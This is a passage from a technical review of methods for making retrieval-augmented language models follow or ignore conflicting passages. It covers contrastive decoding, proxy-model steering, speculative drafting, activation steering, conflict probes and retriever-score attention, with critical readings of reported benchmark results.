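The passage doesn't change the probability of "New", so ordinary CAD doesn't raise its weight, and a system that picks the most likely token answers "Boston". To match the whole-answer result, CAD would have to multiply each first token's weight by a correction for what could follow. For "New", the correction is 0.9² / 0.1 + 0.1² / 0.9, or about 8.1, which raises its weight from 0.4 to 3.2. "Boston" has nothing after it, so its correction is 1 and its weight stays at 0.6.

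Tan and colleagues prove that exact sampling needs such a correction at every token except the last. Computing it requires summing over every possible continuation, which is impractical for long answers. They approximate it with a beam search, which extends several partial answers by a block of tokens, scores each one with the contrast so far, and continues from the best. Their error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the block length, but this worst-case bound is uninformative when much of the answer is still to come.

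They tested the search on reasoning questions, contrasting a prompt that describes the reasoning as excellent with one that describes it as wrong. Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.0% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 57.0% using ordinary beam search. At the same contrast strength, it scored 23.5% on graduate-level science questions, slightly below the 24.7% from ordinary beam search. The main comparison leaves out token-by-token contrast and RAG, so it can't show how much accuracy CAD loses through its shortcut, although CAD loses none when the answer is a single token.

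### Steering a large model with small ones

Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model is expensive, but retraining a small one is not. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, train two small models, or proxies, and leave the large one alone. Their method, CSKS, fine-tunes one proxy to follow the passage and the other to answer from memory despite it. Each trains on 7,568 examples. When a question arrives, all three models read the same passage and question, and the system combines their logits:

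score(y) = large-model logit + alpha × (passage-proxy logit − memory-proxy logit)

This has the same form as the trained optimum above, with the large model as the starting point and the reward coming from the two proxies.

Each test question offered two options, the passage's false answer, which counted as correct, and the true one. The table shows accuracy with harder questions weighted more heavily. The proxies had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

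| Large model and question source | No fix | Prompt | CAD | CSKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, MuSiQue | 38.1 | 53.1 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3-70B, PopQA | 34.3 | 57.1 | 32.7 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MuSiQue | 42.6 | 52.3 | 67.7 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, PopQA | 43.6 | 54.6 | 67.8 | 92.2 |

Wang and colleagues argue that CAD fails on large models because these models rely strongly on what they have memorised, so removing the passage gives too weak a signal. This explanation fits the Llama results but not the Qwen results, where CAD gained about 25 points. On Llama, prompting the model to follow the passage achieved at least half the gain from CSKS.

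A negative alpha makes the large model rely more on memory, so the same two proxies can shift it in either direction. Strong settings lower the model's scores. At an alpha of 2, Qwen2.5-72B's score fell from 86.5% to 83.1% on a selection of MMLU subjects, and from 54.5% to 46.6% on questions that combine facts from several documents. At an alpha of 1, the losses were between 1 and 2 points.

Two 7-billion-parameter proxies add roughly 19% to the computation per token of a 72-billion-parameter model, and two 3-billion-parameter proxies, which worked about as well, add 8%. CSKS can also steer a model through an API that returns only the five most likely tokens, because the operator runs the proxies locally and has their complete logits. With an alpha of 1, CSKS raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's MuSiQue score from 51.2 to 76.3. That test is easier than ordinary RAG, where the five returned tokens may not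 include the passage's answer.

#### One small model that also saves time

In *SFAD*, Chen, Wang and Hu (2026) use a single trained model and also get faster answers. They build on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. They trained the draft model, Qwen3-1.7B, with DPO on about 36,000 pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers, half of them from ConFiQA. The large model was an unmodified Qwen3-14B.

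At each step, SFAD multiplies the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' predictions (the metric AdaCAD uses) by a measure of the draft model's certainty. If the product is above 0.5, SFAD raises the large model's logits for tokens that the draft model favours. Otherwise, speculative decoding continues as usual. For example, a divergence of 0.89 and a certainty of 0.97 give 0.86, so SFAD adjusts the logits. A divergence of 0.55 and a certainty of 0.30 give about 0.17, so it leaves them unchanged.

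Because of this threshold, SFAD acts only when the large model gives the passage's answer a low probability. In the earlier Ireland example, the large model gives "1971" a probability of 0.43. Even if the draft model were completely certain of "1971", the divergence would be only 0.37, so SFAD would leave "1922" as the most likely answer.

| Method on Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | PopQA | Time relative to ordinary decoding |
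|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 53.9% | 41.8% | 78.2% | 1.00 |
| CAD | 41.4% | 39.5% | 71.3% | 2.00 |
| AdaCAD | 82.1% | 45.6% | 77.4% | 2.15 |
| SFAD | 85.1% | 52.2% | 86.4% | 0.82 |

AdaCAD scores 28 points higher than ordinary decoding on TriviaQA, a suspiciously large gain for a method that makes small adjustments. The scores are based on exact matches, so answer format may explain part of the gain. SFAD's speed comes mostly from drafting. In a separate test, it generated tokens 2.48 times as fast as ordinary decoding, compared with 2.18 times for standard speculative decoding.

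Neither SFAD nor CSKS was compared with a large model trained on the same examples. The results show that a small trained model can improve a large one, but not how much accuracy an operator loses by leaving the large model untrained.

### One direction inside the model

Some hybrids need no second model to generate an answer. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found a single direction in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that controls whether the model answers from the passage or from memory.

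They first fine-tuned the model to obey two instructions, one to ignore the passage and one to use only the passage. Then they froze its weights and took pairs of prompts that differed only in that instruction. They searched for a direction u such that copying one prompt's value along u into the other would switch the answer. To steer the model, the system changes the hidden state h, the list of numbers that layer 16 passes on for the last token:

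new h = h − (u · h) × u + c × u

Here u has length 1, and u · h is the current value along u. Setting c to 6 makes the model follow the passage, and setting it to −6 makes the model use memory. If the current value is 1.5, setting c to −6 shifts the state by −7.5 along u and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The extra arithmetic is negligible.

Minder and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model gave the passage's answer in one mode and its own answer in the other. The fine-tuned model scored 95% with written instructions and 83% with steering alone. With the same steering direction, the original instruction-tuned model scored 73%, well above its score with written instructions. This supports Gupta and Gupta's conclusion that training mainly strengthens a preference the model already has. An operator could therefore fine-tune a copy to find the direction, then discard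 the copy and steer the original.

The method works best when the model can copy the answer from the passage, and less well when it has to use the passage in a calculation. Someone also has to choose c, because the direction carries no information about which source is right.

### Detecting a conflict before answering

Other systems train a detector to find conflicts automatically. ProbeRAG, the method in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, reads the conflict from the model's hidden states, which form separate clusters for statements that agree with its memory and statements that contradict it. It trains two things: a small classifier, or probe, that distinguishes the clusters, and the language model itself. The model's training loss is

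(1 − lambda) × ordinary SFT loss + lambda × average of (1 − attention weight on conflicting statements)

The second term trains the model to attend more to statements that contradict its memory. Accuracy peaked with lambda between 0.1 and 0.3 and fell at higher values.

When a question arrives, GPT-4o splits the passage into single statements, and a small encoder discards those unrelated to the question. The probe checks the rest, the system puts tags around the conflicting ones, and the fine-tuned model answers in one stream.

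With Llama-3.1-8B on the single-fact ConFiQA questions, ProbeRAG raised exact match from 49.0% to 91.7%. CANOE, the best purely trained method, reached 77.7%, and COIECD, the best decoding method, reached 60.1%. ProbeRAG had trained on other ConFiQA questions, and removing any one of the probe, the attention term or the filtering step lowered its score by only 4 to 5 points. Removing parts lowered the score more on FaithEval, which ProbeRAG had not trained on. The full system scored 64.4% there, but without the probe it scored 47.6%, below the original model's 53.1%.

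The probe was 97% accurate on facts like its training data and 82% to 88% on the RAG benchmarks. ProbeRAG gives the passage more attention in every conflict, so it would also reinforce a false passage.

A lighter design, TCR, leaves the language model's weights frozen. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) train two encoders in *Seeing through the Conflict*. One judges whether a passage is on the same subject as the question, and the other judges whether the two are factually consistent. A third signal estimates whether the model can answer without retrieved passages. A small network converts the three signals into vectors, which the system places before the prompt along with 20 trained vectors. These additions amount to 0.3% of the model's parameters and slow generation by about 6%.

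With Llama-3-8B on questions built from TriviaQA, TCR raised the score for filling gaps in the model's knowledge from 42.4 to 69.2. It is unclear whether TCR helps the model resist misleading passages. TCR raised the measure of being misled from 19.5 to 61.9, but Ye and colleagues say that lower is better on this measure and also mark the highest values as the best.

### Giving the model the retriever's scores

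A retriever gives each document a relevance score, but a standard RAG prompt includes only the text. *OpenDecoder* (Mo, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to use the scores as well. It divides each document's score by the highest one, gives the question and instructions a score of 1, and multiplies the model's attention scores by these numbers before converting the results into attention weights. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to this change, using document lists that include weak and irrelevant results in random order.

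OpenDecoder runs one decoding stream at answer time. The retriever's scores require no extra computation, though the full version adds scores from two other models. The table gives average F1 over five question sets for Qwen2.5-3B with ten documents. RbFT, a rival method, fine-tunes a model to spot bad passages and extract useful ones.

| Documents | SFT without scores | RbFT | OpenDecoder |
|---|---|---|---|
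| Original top ten | 29.7 | 34.2 | 34.9 |
| Second half replaced with weaker or irrelevant ones | 30.0 | 32.1 | 34.2 |
| All irrelevant | 22.8 | 25.5 | 27.7 |

Adding only the retriever's scores to SFT gained about 3 of the 5 points in the first row, and training on noisy lists contributed to the rest. The lead over RbFT is small with ordinary search results and grows to about 2 points with worse ones.

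Mo and colleagues suggest that when every document is irrelevant, low scores make the model rely on its memory instead. Their formula only partly allows this, because dividing by the highest score gives the top document a score of 1 even if it is useless. The scores also measure relevance rather than accuracy, so a false page that closely matches the question would still score highly.

Retrieval scores can guide contrastive decoding without training. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) computes separate logits for each passage and weights them by retrieval score, with negative weights for the least relevant passages.

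### The missing experiments

Ye and colleagues ran the closest test of contrastive decoding on a trained system when they added an existing contrastive method, CD², to TCR. This lowered the score for filling knowledge gaps by 0.7 to 1.6 points in every combination of three models and two question sets. It also cut generation speed from 26.7 to 22.5 tokens per second. The language model's original weights had not been changed, so the test is only weak evidence about a model trained with DPO or GRPO. Lee and colleagues' November 2026 comparison of contrastive methods also used standard instruction-tuned models.

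The derivation at the start of this section gives a reason to expect trouble from adding CAD at its usual strength. Suppose that training has already had the effect of CAD with an alpha of A, and the operator then applies CAD with an alpha of B, subtracting the original model's no-passage logits. The combined alpha is

(1 + A) × (1 + B) − 1

Two alpha settings of 0.5 combine to 1.25, and two of 1 combine to 3. In the November comparison by Lee and colleagues, CAD already scored 7.7 points below plain sampling on ordinary passages at an alpha of 2. A fair experiment would therefore retune alpha after training and include questions where the passage and the model's memory agree.

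The reverse combination would use CAD to write training answers, then fine-tune the model to produce them from a single prompt. This could keep some of CAD's benefit without its second stream. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) does something similar for general instruction-following, but it contrasts a model before and after instruction training, not prompts with and without a passage. The idea seems untested for RAG. The training set would need filtering, or the model would also learn CAD's mistakes, such as answering "two" when the passage gives 111.
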